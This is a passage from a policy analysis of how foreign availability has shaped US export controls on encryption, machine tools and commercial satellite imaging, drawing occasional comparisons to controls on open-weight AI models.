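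The German company Brokat broke into the internet banking software business by offering banks stronger encryption than exported American browsers provided, and by 1998 it had half of the European market. At most a tenth of its revenue came from encryption. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) reprinted these figures from the findings of a committee that advised the Commerce Department. American companies had apparently lost a market much larger than the one for encryption itself because of the export limit.

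Nobody had a reliable figure for the total loss. The Commerce Department sent a questionnaire to about 200 companies, but only 36 replied. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the department, concluded that many companies could not or would not quantify the effect (Reinsch (1996), in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy*).

### Counting the foreign products

In October 1993 the software developer Ray Ozzie used a laptop and modem to show a House committee how to download a DES encryption program from a server in Germany. Weitzner (1993), of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, reported that the committee loved it. At the same hearing Walker presented a survey for the Software Publishers Association. The researchers had gathered product literature, trade articles and tips from the internet, had at least two people check each entry, and called sellers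 about unclear details. They found 264 foreign products, 123 of which used DES.

TIS kept counting encryption products until 1997, and a George Washington University team led by Lance Hoffman updated the figures in 1999. In *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016), Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar tried to replicate the 1999 survey.

| Date of count | Foreign products | Countries | American products |
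|---|---|---|---|
| October 1993 | 264 | 21 | 288 |
| December 1997 | 656 | 29 | 963 |
| May 1999 | 805 | 35 | Not recounted |
| February 2016 | 546 | 54 | 319 |

Hoffman's team worked for about three weeks, partly with money from Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry lobbying group. It posted a questionnaire to mailing lists and newsgroups but found most new products through companies' websites. At least 167 of the 805 products used algorithms with longer keys than DES. The longer keys mattered because in 1998 a $250,000 machine had found a DES key by trying keys one after another. Many products that counted as strong in 1993 no longer protected valuable secrets in 1999.

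The 2016 count was part of a later dispute over whether the government should make companies build in access for the police. Its lower total does not mean that foreign supply had shrunk, since each team counted whatever it could find, and Schneier and colleagues found very few of the 1999 products still on the market. Sixteen years after the United States relaxed its controls, almost two-thirds of the products still came from other countries, and 44 per cent of the foreign ones were free, according to Help Net Security's *Government-mandated crypto backdoors are pointless, says report*. This suggests that US limits on American products were not the only reason foreign encryption existed in the 1990s.

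Schneier and colleagues also wrote that the 1999 survey had shown that export controls did nothing to reduce the availability of encryption worldwide. The survey could not show that, because it counted the products that existed under the controls and could not measure how many there would have been without them.

### The government's own study

The Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, did their own study in 1995 and released a declassified version in January 1996. Commerce collected market information through 31 embassies. The NSA bought 28 foreign products and had its codebreakers examine them.

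Reinsch told senators that American companies had few serious foreign competitors in general software such as word processors and databases. Customers chose those products for their main function, so the controls had done little harm so far. Security software companies did face competition, especially from Britain, Germany and Israel, and many could not sell abroad at all because a weakened security product was useless.

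*Department of Commerce Releases Study on the International Market for Encryption Software* (1996) reported that foreign products varied widely in quality and that some were less secure than advertised. Walker had reached a different view in 1993, after his company bought products from six foreign suppliers and judged them first-rate. Hoffman's team later concluded from its own purchases that foreign and American products were comparable on average, but it published no test results. Outsiders could not check the NSA's work either, because officials had blacked out the analysis of the 28 products in the public copies, as Wolfe pointed out in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products* (1998).

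### What a count could prove

A product can use a strong algorithm and still be easy to break. Suppose a program encrypts with 128-bit keys but derives each key from the time of day in seconds. A day has 86,400 seconds, so an eavesdropper who knows how the program works needs to try at most that many keys. The survey would list the program as strong, and most buyers could not tell it from a secure one.

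An American company could lose a sale to a foreign product even if that product was less secure than advertised, as the government's own study acknowledged. But the NSA lost nothing if a target switched to a foreign product that it could break. The surveys were therefore fairly good evidence that the limit hurt American business, but much weaker evidence that it had stopped helping American intelligence.

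Officials also distinguished between products that existed and products that people used. In July 1993 a government representative said that availability was not enough and that the surveyors should assess the effect on the market. Walker replied that for other goods, Commerce required only proof that foreign products existed. He was partly right. The statutory test did not include market share, but it did require sufficient quantity and comparable quality.

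The dispute was still going in June 1999, when the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on a bill to loosen the controls. According to the committee's record, *S. 798, The Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade* (1999), Senator John Ashcroft asked whether terrorists could buy encryption from the German company Siemens and use it to communicate with people in the United States without breaking American law. Reinsch said yes, and added that the policy had never been meant to prevent it. Ashcroft objected that officials kept using this very threat to justify the policy.

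Barbara McNamara, the NSA's deputy director, answered that the agency could deal with one terrorist who used strong encryption but was worried about "ubiquitous" encryption. Much of the world's communication was still unencrypted, and many of the agency's targets had never bothered to protect theirs. If every American email program encrypted messages automatically, those targets would be protected without any effort. The existence of 805 products did not refute this argument, because most people had installed none of them.

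### Executive Order 13026

In 1996 the government decided to move commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to Commerce's list. This was a problem for supporters of the limit because the foreign availability test applied to Commerce's controls, so companies could have filed claims citing hundreds of foreign products.

President Bill Clinton ended that option in November with *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), better known as Executive Order 13026. He determined that exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and made the foreign availability provisions inapplicable to the transferred encryption products. The Secretary of Commerce could still consider foreign products but did not have to lift a control because of them.

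McNamara's point about automatic encryption is a good reason for such an order. It depends only on American software being so widespread that changing it would change what ordinary users did, so it holds even if foreign products were good and easy to get. The argument applies less well to AI, because someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model has to seek one out, whereas an intelligence target could be protected by encryption without choosing it.

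Clinton's second reason was that officials could not discuss foreign availability in public or in court without revealing classified information. This concern was plausible. If the NSA could break a popular foreign product, the correct response to a company citing that product would be that it was not of comparable quality. Publishing that response would warn the product's users. Even unexplained decisions could reveal the weakness, since anyone could compare the claims that succeeded with those that failed. Officials assessing a foreign open-weight model would have less need for secrecy, because outsiders could run the same tests.

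In 1999, Reinsch added a broader argument, telling Ashcroft that if foreign availability always decided the matter, the United States would have no controls on machine tools, biological toxins or the ingredients of chemical weapons, because it had a monopoly on almost none of them. His argument shows why availability should not be the only criterion, but Clinton's order went further. Unlike the President's ordinary override, it had no time limit and required no talks with the supplier's government, and it left companies no way to test the government's reasons.

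The government also used the limit to encourage companies to adopt key recovery, in which someone keeps a spare key that the police can obtain with a court order. Officials made products with key recovery easy to export and other products hard to export. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that this also influenced what companies sold at home, because they did not want to maintain two versions. Clinton's order listed promoting key recovery among the appropriate controls. This influence over American software had little to do with what foreigners could already buy, and officials would have lost it if they had lifted the limit because of foreign products.

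### American companies that went abroad

After failing to sell its 40-bit email program, TIS had its new London office hire British scientists to write another version. They worked from the same public specifications and used DES and other algorithms already available in Britain. Walker believed that TIS could import the British program and sell it in the United States, although it could not have exported the American one to Britain. He thought the export limit had achieved nothing except to move American jobs abroad.

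Other companies bought foreign products or firms. According to Schneier's *International Cryptography*, RSA Data Security acquired the rights to an Australian product, and the Russian company Elvis+ became part of an American firm. Hoffman and colleagues observed that buyers often left the foreign experts abroad so that the buyers could ship products from countries with looser rules.

A third method was to let a foreign partner add its own encryption to an American program. The Commerce Department's advisers considered these arrangements very risky under US law, though not illegal in themselves. Clinton had also ordered Commerce to control technical help to foreigners, so an American engineer who explained too much might need a licence. The advisers concluded that companies in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel had gained skills as a result.

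The limit therefore helped create some of the foreign supply that industry cited against it. American computer exports had also added to foreign supply, but those machines were still American. Foreign programmers had written the encryption code, and US officials had no say over what they did with it.

### What changed in 1999 and 2000

The limit rose in steps. From the end of 1996, companies could export 56-bit products if they submitted a plan to develop key recovery. Two years later, they could export 56-bit products without such a plan and send 128-bit products to banks, health organisations and online merchants in 46 countries, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000). DES, which used 56-bit keys, had already been broken by then.

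The PROTECT Act, the bill before the Senate committee in June 1999, would have brought back a version of the foreign availability test. A company could have exported a product with a key longer than 64 bits if a comparable foreign product was available, or would be within 12 months. A board of mostly private-sector members would have decided whether a product met that condition. The Secretary of Commerce would have had 30 days to accept or reject the board's decision, companies could have gone to court, and the President could have overridden the result.

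James Robinson of the Justice Department objected that the bill treated products as equivalent if their strength or key length matched, even if the foreign one was expensive, hard to use or meant for a different purpose. Intel thought the procedure was too slow and unpredictable for companies that replaced their internet products every three months. A House bill, the Security and Freedom through Encryption Act, also had a foreign availability clause for some products. Neither bill became law, but the administration could see from both what Congress might do if the administration waited.

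Foreign products influenced at least one senator. John Kerry told the committee that he had supported a cautious policy, hoping to slow the spread of encryption, but had changed his mind because supply abroad kept growing. He cited Hoffman's figure of 805 products. George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* later described the survey as "arguably leading to changes" in the controls, which seems fair.

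A court case challenged a different part of the rules. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the human-readable source code of an encryption program he had written. The government required a licence even for publication, whereas the later AI Diffusion Rule exempted published model weights. Clinton's order had tried to anticipate free-speech objections by stating that officials controlled software for what it did, not for any information it conveyed. In May 1999 a federal appeals court rejected that reasoning and ruled that the licence requirement unconstitutionally restrained speech. The government sought a rehearing, and the court later withdrew the opinion, so the ruling never became a lasting precedent.

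European governments were also moving away from the American approach. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, including most major producers, had agreed to allow controls on mass-market encryption above 64 bits. US officials presented this as proof that their allies shared their concerns, but the agreement left each government to decide what to approve. The Commerce Department's advisers said German companies could count on getting a licence, and Germany did not demand key recovery. Reinsch acknowledged that the European Union was turning against key recovery and limits on domestic use. McNamara said the administration would consider foreign governments' policies when it reviewed its own that September.

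On 16 September 1999 the administration announced that it would let companies export encryption of any strength to most private customers after a technical review. The rules, which followed on 14 January 2000, also let programmers post freely available source code on the internet, which dealt with much of Bernstein's complaint. In October 2000 the government relaxed the rules again for exports to the European Union and eight other countries, after the EU had freed most of its own trade with those eight countries.

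Foreign availability was probably necessary for this change, since without foreign competitors American companies could hardly have complained of losing sales to them. But it was not sufficient, because Walker had shown Congress 123 foreign DES products in 1993 and the government did not free 56-bit exports until more than five years later. Between January 1995 and January 1999, the number of computers connected to the internet rose from 5.8 million to 43.2 million, so far more businesses needed encryption. Key recovery had also found little support abroad. The Bernstein case helps to explain the new treatment of source code, but not why the government let companies export finished products.

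The government never formally found that comparable encryption was available abroad. After loosening its controls, it still required advance reviews, reports after export, and licences for strong encryption going to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). An American company could have to wait for a review while a foreign competitor sold an equivalent product.

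## What did machine tools show about judging comparable quality?

Officials kept their tests of foreign encryption secret, so outsiders could not check whether the foreign products were comparable. Machine tools were also hard to judge, even though manufacturers print accuracy figures in their brochures. Manufacturers did not all measure accuracy in the same way, and the figures left out much of what makes a machine useful.

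A machine tool cuts or grinds a solid piece of material, usually metal, into a part. In a computer-controlled tool, a small dedicated computer called the numerical controller moves the cutter and the part according to a program. Each independent direction of movement is an axis. A typical five-axis machine has three straight axes and two that rotate. Some five-axis machines only tilt the part between cuts. The toolmaker GROB's *Is Your Shop Ready for 5-Axis Machining?* explains that in simultaneous machining, the rotary axes keep moving during the cut, so the tool can follow a curved surface.

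Submarine propeller blades curve in several directions, and their exact shape affects how much noise they make. *Critical Technology Assessment of Five Axis Simultaneous Control Machine Tools* (Watts, Bolton and Miller, 2009) lists quiet propellers among the military uses of advanced machine tools, along with turbine blades, nuclear weapons and parts for gyroscopes, which help a missile sense its own movement. The same kinds of machine make aircraft parts and shoe-sole moulds. Accuracy matters because a badly made bearing can make a gyroscope drift, and a slight imbalance can wreck the fast-spinning rotor of a uranium-enrichment centrifuge.

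Toolmakers state accuracy in microns, or thousandths of a millimetre. Governments based their controls on both accuracy and the number of axes. In 2009 an American company needed a licence to send China any milling machine that could move five axes together, regardless of its accuracy. A machine with three or four axes needed a licence only if it was accurate enough. For lathes, which spin the part against the cutter, the United States changed the accuracy limit from 4.5 to 3.0 microns in 2013 (Federal Register, 2013), which removed the control on machines that were accurate to 4 microns but no better.

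### The bearing grinders of 1972

In 1972 the Commerce Department reversed a 1961 decision and let an American company sell machines for making precision ball bearings to the Soviet Union. GAO's *Details of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983) does not name the company, but the case matches that of the Bryant Chucking Grinder Company.

Four months before the approval, a committee of officials from several departments had unanimously recommended refusal, even though its members knew that several foreign manufacturers sold comparable equipment and that the United States had failed to persuade its COCOM allies to control it. The White House received the committee's advice just before President Nixon visited Moscow. After he returned, the government reconsidered, citing the foreign suppliers. Nixon's stated policy did not accept foreign availability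 as a reason to allow exports that would contribute significantly to Soviet military production.

The Commerce Department then sent one technician to a Swiss bearing manufacturer that had reportedly sold miniature bearings and grinders to the Soviet Union. The technician watched American and Swiss grinders run side by side, talked at length with a senior official at the plant, and concluded "without reservation" that the machines were comparable. The American exporter and machine tool trade association officials agreed, though both had an interest in the sale. The Defense Department withdrew its objection, and nobody addressed whether the Swiss could be persuaded to stop selling.

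Watching the machines side by side gave better evidence than a brochure, but only about quality. According to GAO, the officials also knew that the American machines would probably ease a Soviet military shortage of precision bearings. If there was a shortage, the Swiss had not supplied enough machines to end it, so the sale would probably have failed the later legal test of sufficient quantity.

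Critics later said that the grinders had transformed Soviet missiles. Sutton, in *The Best Enemy Money Can Buy*, devoted a section to American ball bearings in missile guidance. A passage quoted by the blog WeaponsMan says Bryant's machines let the Soviets put several separately aimed warheads on one missile and improve their accuracy. The timing makes the claim about warheads doubtful. The Soviet Union first deployed such a missile in 1974, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). That left about two years to install the grinders, make the bearings, and build and test the guidance systems.

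It is more plausible that the Bryant grinders contributed to later missiles. Gustafson (1981), in *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, found that the Soviets learned well from foreign technology in military fields where they were already skilled. But if the Swiss grinders were as good as the technician thought, the Soviets could have made some of the same bearings without Bryant's machines. Settling the dispute would require knowing which machines made the bearings in which missiles.

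### Toshiba and Kongsberg

By 1980 the Soviet navy had learned from a spy ring led by John Walker, an American, that the United States could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. A Soviet trade organisation looked for machines that could make quieter propellers. A small Japanese trading firm put it in touch with Toshiba Machine, in which Toshiba held 50.8 per cent of the shares, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Case*.

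*The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes the 1981 contracts, under which Toshiba Machine supplied four nine-axis milling machines and the Norwegian state-owned company Kongsberg supplied the numerical controllers. Both companies needed export licences under the COCOM rules. They told their governments that the machines had only two axes and were going to a civilian plant in Leningrad. Toshiba's application named a model that was not in its sales brochures, but no Japanese inspector questioned it.

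Accounts differ on how the sales came to light. In one, an employee of the trading firm threatened to reveal them unless paid, and later wrote to COCOM. A Detroit newspaper published the story in April 1987.

A Pentagon official estimated that the Soviets had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion in response. Those figures deserve caution because Soviet engineers had also made their own advances. US officials first suspected that the nine-axis machines had made the submarine propellers. They later pointed to four five-axis machines that Toshiba had sold in 1984, and thought the Soviets had used the larger nine-axis machines for aircraft carriers. If they were right, the machines with the higher axis count on the control list mattered less to submarines than the five-axis ones.

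### Should illegal supply count?

An American toolmaker who learned of the sales in 1985 could have asked Commerce to lift US controls because the Soviets could already get such machines from Japan. Under the legal test Watts and colleagues describe, a product is available if a country can get it from another country "whose export controls are not effective" or which approves licences as a formality. Illegal supply can therefore count, but one smuggled shipment is not enough to show that a country's controls don't work.

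The American company would have had a fair argument, because Japanese inspectors had accepted a false description and Toshiba Machine had broken the rules again in 1984. Eight machines may also have been a sufficient quantity, since each could make many propellers.

But governments friendly to Washington could stop the supply. Japan banned Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year and lengthened prison terms for violations. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and ended support for the equipment it had already delivered. Nearly three years after the scandal, Tokyo seemed committed to much stricter enforcement, according to a paper published by the National Academies. If the United States had lifted its control because of the illegal sales, American companies could have supplied the Soviet navy just as Japan was cutting it off.

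An earlier case shows what can happen when export controls ignore illegal supply. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, applied to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government refused, then changed its mind because the Soviets could get such presses from France, and asked COCOM for an exception. Wrubel recounts that French companies had exported the presses without seeking COCOM's approval. COCOM refused the American request because France had never admitted to the sales. Cyril Bath lost the order even though the Soviets had already obtained presses from France.

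Officials should judge illegal foreign supply by whether enforcement can still end it. Enforcement could end the supply of new propeller machines, spare parts and service, but it can't end the supply of published AI weights, even if the developer broke its own country's law by posting them. An indexed limit that ignored illegally published weights would leave out models that anyone could still download, though officials would also have to decide whether to count weights stolen from an American company.

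### The 2009 assessment

By the 2000s, Chinese companies were making their own five-axis machines. The Association for Manufacturing Technology, which represents American toolmakers, gave the Commerce Department data on Chinese and Taiwanese models. Its lobbyist, Paul Freedenberg, had argued for a decade that the technology was mature and that efforts to deny it to China would fail. The department opened a study in 2008.

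Watts and colleagues surveyed 20 manufacturers and 109 distributors in the United States, then 78 of their customers. They also gathered information on foreign machines from websites, brochures and trade shows. They found 20 Chinese companies offering 112 models and 22 Taiwanese companies offering 64.

The control specified only that five axes could move together, so all of these machines matched in that narrow sense. To compare quality, the researchers asked the American companies which measure was best. Most chose volumetric accuracy, which is how precisely a machine can place its tool anywhere in its working space, but toolmakers had no widely accepted standard for it. The study therefore used linear positioning accuracy, the error along one straight axis.

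Most foreign makers gave no accuracy figure or did not say which standard they had used, so only 23 of the 112 Chinese models could be compared. The figures below are the stated accuracies under ISO 230-2, the main international standard, for machines whose straight axes were all under two metres long. Smaller numbers are better.

| Country | Makers compared | Models compared | Stated accuracy, in microns |
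|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5 | 8 | 8 to 12 |
| Taiwan | 7 | 17 | 8 to 10 |
| United States | 11 | 91 | 3 to 35 |

The best American accuracy figure was much better than the best Chinese one. The study concluded that small machines accurate to 8 microns or worse, and medium-sized machines accurate to 16 microns or worse, were available in China and Taiwan. Its findings on the largest machines were less certain, and it had too little data on grinders. Its summary called Chinese and Taiwanese accuracy "comparable to the United States", which was a broader claim than this evidence supported.

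The evidence on quantity was mixed. One Chinese company had sold five-axis machines to institutes that built spacecraft and launch vehicles, which is good evidence that the machines met some military needs. But the study also cited China's output of 126,268 computer-controlled machine tools in 2007, which included much simpler machines. American manufacturers put their lost sales at $95.8 million over four years, but they had often lost them to German and French competitors rather than Chinese ones. Those competitors also needed licences, and the department had no evidence that their governments' controls were ineffective, so their sales could not support the finding.

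The study recommended easing exports of machines that China could already make and setting an accuracy limit for five-axis machines in the international control lists. The Wassenaar list had such a limit by December 2014, when members agreed to replace accuracy with another measure. The limit matched the study's advice, and the study may have helped bring it about. But when the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted the newer measure in May 2015, it did not mention the study, although in the same rule it credited its own assessment of China for the new treatment of etching tools.

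### Accuracy and repeatability

The study also found a machine with a stated accuracy of 8 microns under ISO 230-2 and 4 microns under a Japanese standard, JIS B 6192. If a control covered machines accurate to 6 microns or better, this machine would need a licence based on the Japanese figure but not on the ISO figure. The discrepancy is odd because the study lists the 1999 edition of the Japanese standard as equivalent to the 1997 edition of ISO 230-2. The maker may have used different editions, or stated one figure as plus or minus 4 microns, which is a total range of 8 microns.

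A machine's stated accuracy can also differ from its measured accuracy, because export rules let a manufacturer state one figure for a whole model, based on an average from a sample.

The measure that replaced accuracy on the Wassenaar list was unidirectional positioning repeatability. Positioning accuracy reflects how far the tool ends up from where the program sent it. Repeatability reflects how closely it returns to the same place when it approaches from the same direction. The simplified example below uses the largest error as the accuracy and the spread between landing points as the repeatability. (The real standards use statistics from many measurements.)

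| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Where the tool lands | 5 to 6 microns too far | Within 1.5 microns on either side of the target |
| Accuracy | 6 microns | 1.5 microns |
| Repeatability | 1 micron | 3 microns |
| Licence needed if the limit is 3 microns of accuracy? | No | Yes |
| Licence needed if the limit is 1.1 microns of repeatability? | Yes | No |

Machine A looks worse, but its error is almost constant. If the owner programs the controller to stop 5.5 microns earlier, a correction toolmakers call compensation, the tool will land within half a micron of its target. Machine B's errors vary from one movement to the next, so no fixed correction can remove them. A limit on accuracy could therefore miss a machine that a buyer could easily improve after delivery, a loophole the Bureau of Industry and Security said the new measure might close.

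For five-axis machines, the new repeatability limits were 1.1 microns if the axis was under a metre long, 1.4 microns from one metre up to four, and 6 microns for anything longer. Owners of used machines might have no repeatability figure, so the Bureau suggested estimating it as about a third of the accuracy figure. For machine A, that estimate is 2 microns, twice the true figure, so the machine would be wrongly exempt from the control.

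Repeatability is a better guide than accuracy to what a skilled buyer could achieve with a machine. But it describes only one straight axis at a time, and the quality of a propeller depends on how well all the axes work together.

### Differences that the figures hide

When Watts and colleagues asked American customers what they considered in a five-axis machine, 79 per cent named rigidity and durability, 78 per cent precision and repeatability, and 56 per cent service and support. The legal test also covers maintainability and service life. But Watts and colleagues judged comparable quality by accuracy alone, and the customers they surveyed compared American machines with foreign ones in general, mostly from Japan and Germany. The study gave no evidence on how long a Chinese machine lasted or how quickly its maker could repair it.

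A machine's ability also depends on its controller. Chinese and Western toolmakers most often used the same one, the Siemens 840D, so some Chinese machines relied partly on a German supplier. The Soviets understood this in 1981, when they bought Norwegian controllers and propeller software along with the Japanese machines, plus five years of service and spare parts. Without these extras, a nine-axis machine would have matched Toshiba's on the control list but might have been of little use to a shipyard.

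A machine tool with safeguards can be less dangerous than an equally accurate one without them. Several Japanese manufacturers had fitted devices that disabled a machine if the owner moved it, so the machine was harder to divert from a car factory to a weapons plant. Developers cannot add a comparable lock to open-weight models.

Officials can also compare the right figures and still miss a dangerous capability. In 1970 Commerce licensed the export of five seismic data processing systems to the Soviet Union, which wanted them for oil exploration. Reviewers checked the equipment's speed and capacity against the control limits and heard that foreign companies sold similar systems. According to GAO, nobody noticed that one component, the array processor, could help find submarines. An AI model that matches a Chinese one on the tests officials choose could likewise have a dangerous ability that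 none of those tests measures.

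## How does a satellite imaging rule tied to foreign supply work?

Since July 2020 the Commerce Department has used foreign supply to decide how tightly it regulates each private satellite system that takes pictures of the Earth. Officials compare each system with foreign ones when the company applies for a licence, and can repeat the comparison as foreign systems improve. Satellite companies therefore don't have to file a claim and wait for an investigation, as American toolmakers did when they wanted a control lifted. This rule is probably the closest thing in US law to an indexed limit in everyday use.

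### Fixed limits and private negotiations

A 1992 law requires private companies to have a licence to operate imaging satellites from the United States. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, issues the licences. Until 2020, officials from several departments settled the conditions of each licence in private. A company could wait 120 days or more to learn how sharp its images could be, where it could send its data, and whether it could take pictures at night. Most of the conditions were permanent.

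This did little harm while American companies had few foreign competitors. By 2020 more than 40 other countries had imaging satellites, according to NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020). The gap between American and foreign companies was clearest in radar imaging, which works at night and through cloud. American companies could not produce images with a resolution finer than 0.5 metres, while some foreign competitors sold them at 0.24 metres. NOAA conceded that strict conditions had arguably led some operators to set up abroad, much as the encryption limits had.

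NOAA first proposed technical criteria for sorting satellites into low-risk and high-risk groups. Companies objected that nearly every commercial system would count as high-risk and that a fixed list would soon be out of date. Several companies and NOAA's own advisory committee suggested sorting satellites by whether buyers could already get the same data elsewhere, and the agency adopted that approach instead of sorting by risk.

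NOAA also saw a problem with relying on foreign supply alone. Even if officials relaxed a limit the moment a foreign company caught up, American companies would be "no better than tied for first place". A ceiling on AI releases has the same problem. NOAA therefore put a time limit on most restrictions, so that they would end even if no foreign company caught up.

### The three tiers

| Tier | Who else offers comparable data | Conditions |
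|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone NOAA doesn't license, usually a foreign supplier | Basic conditions that apply to every licence |
| 2 | Only other companies with NOAA licences | The basic conditions, plus emergency orders to limit imaging and a restriction on close-up pictures of other satellites |
| 3 | Nobody | The Tier 2 conditions, plus any temporary ones written for that system |

The emergency orders are called shutter control. The Secretary of Defense or State can decide that companies must temporarily stop collecting or selling certain images, and Commerce then issues the order. Tier 1 companies are exempt because foreign satellites could keep taking the same images. In Tier 2, every supplier is under US jurisdiction, so an order could cut off the images completely.

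Once Commerce has a complete application, it has seven days to assign a tier and 60 days to decide on the licence. The Defense and State Departments can contest the tier on national security grounds or on the facts about supply. But Commerce cannot refuse a licence because a satellite is too capable or too dangerous. The rule is a safe harbour in the sense used earlier, except that systems outside it are also guaranteed a licence if the company is likely to obey the conditions.

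For a Tier 3 system, Defense and State have 21 days to ask for temporary conditions. Commerce must consider whether the risk is specific and compelling, whether the condition would work, and whether something less restrictive would do. Under eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems*, Commerce has to accept the other departments' findings on these points unless it takes the dispute to a higher level. A temporary condition lasts up to a year, counted roughly from when the satellite first delivers usable data. Commerce can extend it twice, by a year each time. Any further extension requires a personal request from the Secretary of Defense or State.

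### What counts as a match

Data are "substantially the same" if they are a market substitute for what buyers can already get. Officials consider how sharp the images are, which parts of the spectrum they cover, how often the satellites pass over the same place, and several other factors. NOAA chose this market test over asking whether two sets of images posed the same security risk.

Officials judge a satellite by the best it can do. A satellite that can take images at one-metre resolution counts as a one-metre system, even if the company plans to sell them only at five metres. OpenAI applied a similar principle to gpt-oss when it tested what attackers could turn the model into.

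The foreign data must also be "readily and consistently obtainable" by someone other than a government. India's Cartosat-3 satellite could take images at 0.25-metre resolution, as sharp as those of the best American system in 2021. NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering* (2021) left the satellite out of the comparison because access to its data was "very constrained". An AI rule with the same test would not count a powerful Chinese model that only state agencies could use.

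NOAA has published lists of the best foreign systems as a starting point for these decisions. The table compares the 2021 list with the one in NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering* (2023). Smaller numbers are better for everything except radar.

| Type of image | Best foreign system, third quarter of 2021 | Best foreign system, second quarter of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 0.40 m | 0.30 m |
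| Multispectral (several colour bands) | 0.7 m | 0.7 m |
| Hyperspectral (dozens of narrow bands or more) | 10 m | 10 m |
| Night-time | 0.70 m | 0.70 m |
| Short-wave infrared | 20 m | 20 m |
| X-band radar | 51 bits per square metre | 115 bits per square metre |

Foreign suppliers improved in only two of the six categories. If NOAA had combined the categories into a single score, the improvement in radar might have led it to loosen the conditions on infrared satellites that still had no foreign equivalent. An AI index based on average scores would have the same flaw.

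The radar figures use a measure called information density, which replaced simple resolution:

information density = β × log(1 + SNR)

Here β reflects how much detail the radar captures per unit of ground, and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. A sharp but noisy image can therefore rate below a coarser, cleaner one. NOAA treats two systems as comparable if their ratings are within 25 per cent of each other, so an American radar rated at about 64 could have counted as comparable to the foreign best of 51 in 2021. American systems alone can't push the limit up by a further 25 per cent each time, because only suppliers outside NOAA's control can raise it.

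The jump in radar came from the Finnish company ICEYE, whose rating rose from 23 to 115 in less than two years. NOAA took the new figure from a company brochure. Some of the increase may come from a change of method. In 2021 NOAA assumed a resolution of 0.25 metres in one direction for all X-band systems, while the 2023 list gives ICEYE's own figure of 0.05 metres. The listed resolution of China's Jilin-1 satellites also improved, from 0.72 metres at best to 0.30, based on a reseller's advertising. NOAA draws these figures entirely from open sources, which makes the lists easy to update and easy for companies to check, but officials rely heavily on foreign sellers' claims.

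### Moving to a lower tier

Suppose an American satellite takes short-wave infrared images at 10 metres, and only other American companies can match it. It is in Tier 2. When a foreign company starts selling similar images, Commerce can notify the American company that it is now in Tier 1, and the extra conditions end without a new regulation. Companies can send in evidence of foreign data themselves, and Office of Space Commerce's *Tier Categorization* promises to update the thresholds at least quarterly. (The office is part of NOAA and has run the licensing since late 2022.)

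The American satellite stays in Tier 1 even if the foreign company later goes out of business. It moves to a stricter tier only if its owner asks to change the licence, for instance to add a better sensor. Similarly, the limit in Note 2 of the AI Diffusion Rule could hardly fall.

American competition can move a system from Tier 3 to Tier 2, but only a supplier outside NOAA's licensing can move it to Tier 1. The rule thus avoids the circularity that weakened the case for raising the computer limits.

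The regulations also set a true ceiling, which bars American companies from distributing images of Israel sharper than those NOAA has found to be commercially available. In May 2020 that limit was still 2 metres. According to the satellite-tracking site KeepTrack, NOAA later lowered it to 0.4 metres after acknowledging that twelve companies in eight countries already offered sharper images. If the limit was meant to keep pace with the market, the number of companies suggests that it had been out of date for some time.

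### Licences and expired conditions

| Date | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2021 | 61 | 6 | 24 |
| Second quarter of 2023 | 74 | 1 | 22 |

By 2023 about three-quarters of licences were in Tier 1. Tier 2 was almost empty, so nearly every American system had either a foreign rival or no rival. The counts don't show how many systems changed tier and how many were new.

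The first temporary conditions expired on 19 July 2023, three years after the rule took effect. NOAA removed 39 of them, including all those on X-band radar, and reduced the area where it restricts some kinds of imaging to 1 per cent of the Earth's surface. It kept a small number of conditions at the request of the Secretary of Defense, who must justify them again every year. The average time to issue a licence had fallen from 48 days in 2020 to 14, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses*.

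These conditions ended because they reached their time limit, though foreign progress may have influenced which ones the Pentagon tried to keep. NOAA consulted ICEYE's brochure on 17 July, two days before the radar conditions lapsed. But the largest relaxation under the rule did not require anyone to find that a foreign company had caught up.

A Commerce official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the expiry showed "a healthy process" of adapting to foreign competition. Outsiders can't easily judge this, because NOAA had written the conditions separately for each company and did not publish a detailed list of those it removed. The 2023 list of foreign systems also no longer included figures for the best American systems, which had helped applicants guess whether they would be in Tier 2 or Tier 3.

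The tiers were still in force in August 2026. The Satellite Industry Association supports them but wants regular reviews so that outdated conditions don't hold companies back (SIA, *Remote Sensing*). In March 2026 the government proposed a new certificate for space activities that no existing licence clearly covers. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that imaging satellites would keep their current licence. Another firm, DLA Piper (2026), notes that NOAA's licensing office could accept the certificate in place of the separate review that produces temporary conditions.

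### The Iran war

The 2026 war with Iran tested the reasoning behind Tier 1. Planet Labs, a Californian company whose images many news organisations use, delayed its pictures of the Middle East by 96 hours, then by 14 days. On 4 April it told customers that it would withhold them indefinitely, going back to 9 March. The US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do the same, according to Reuters' *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (2026).

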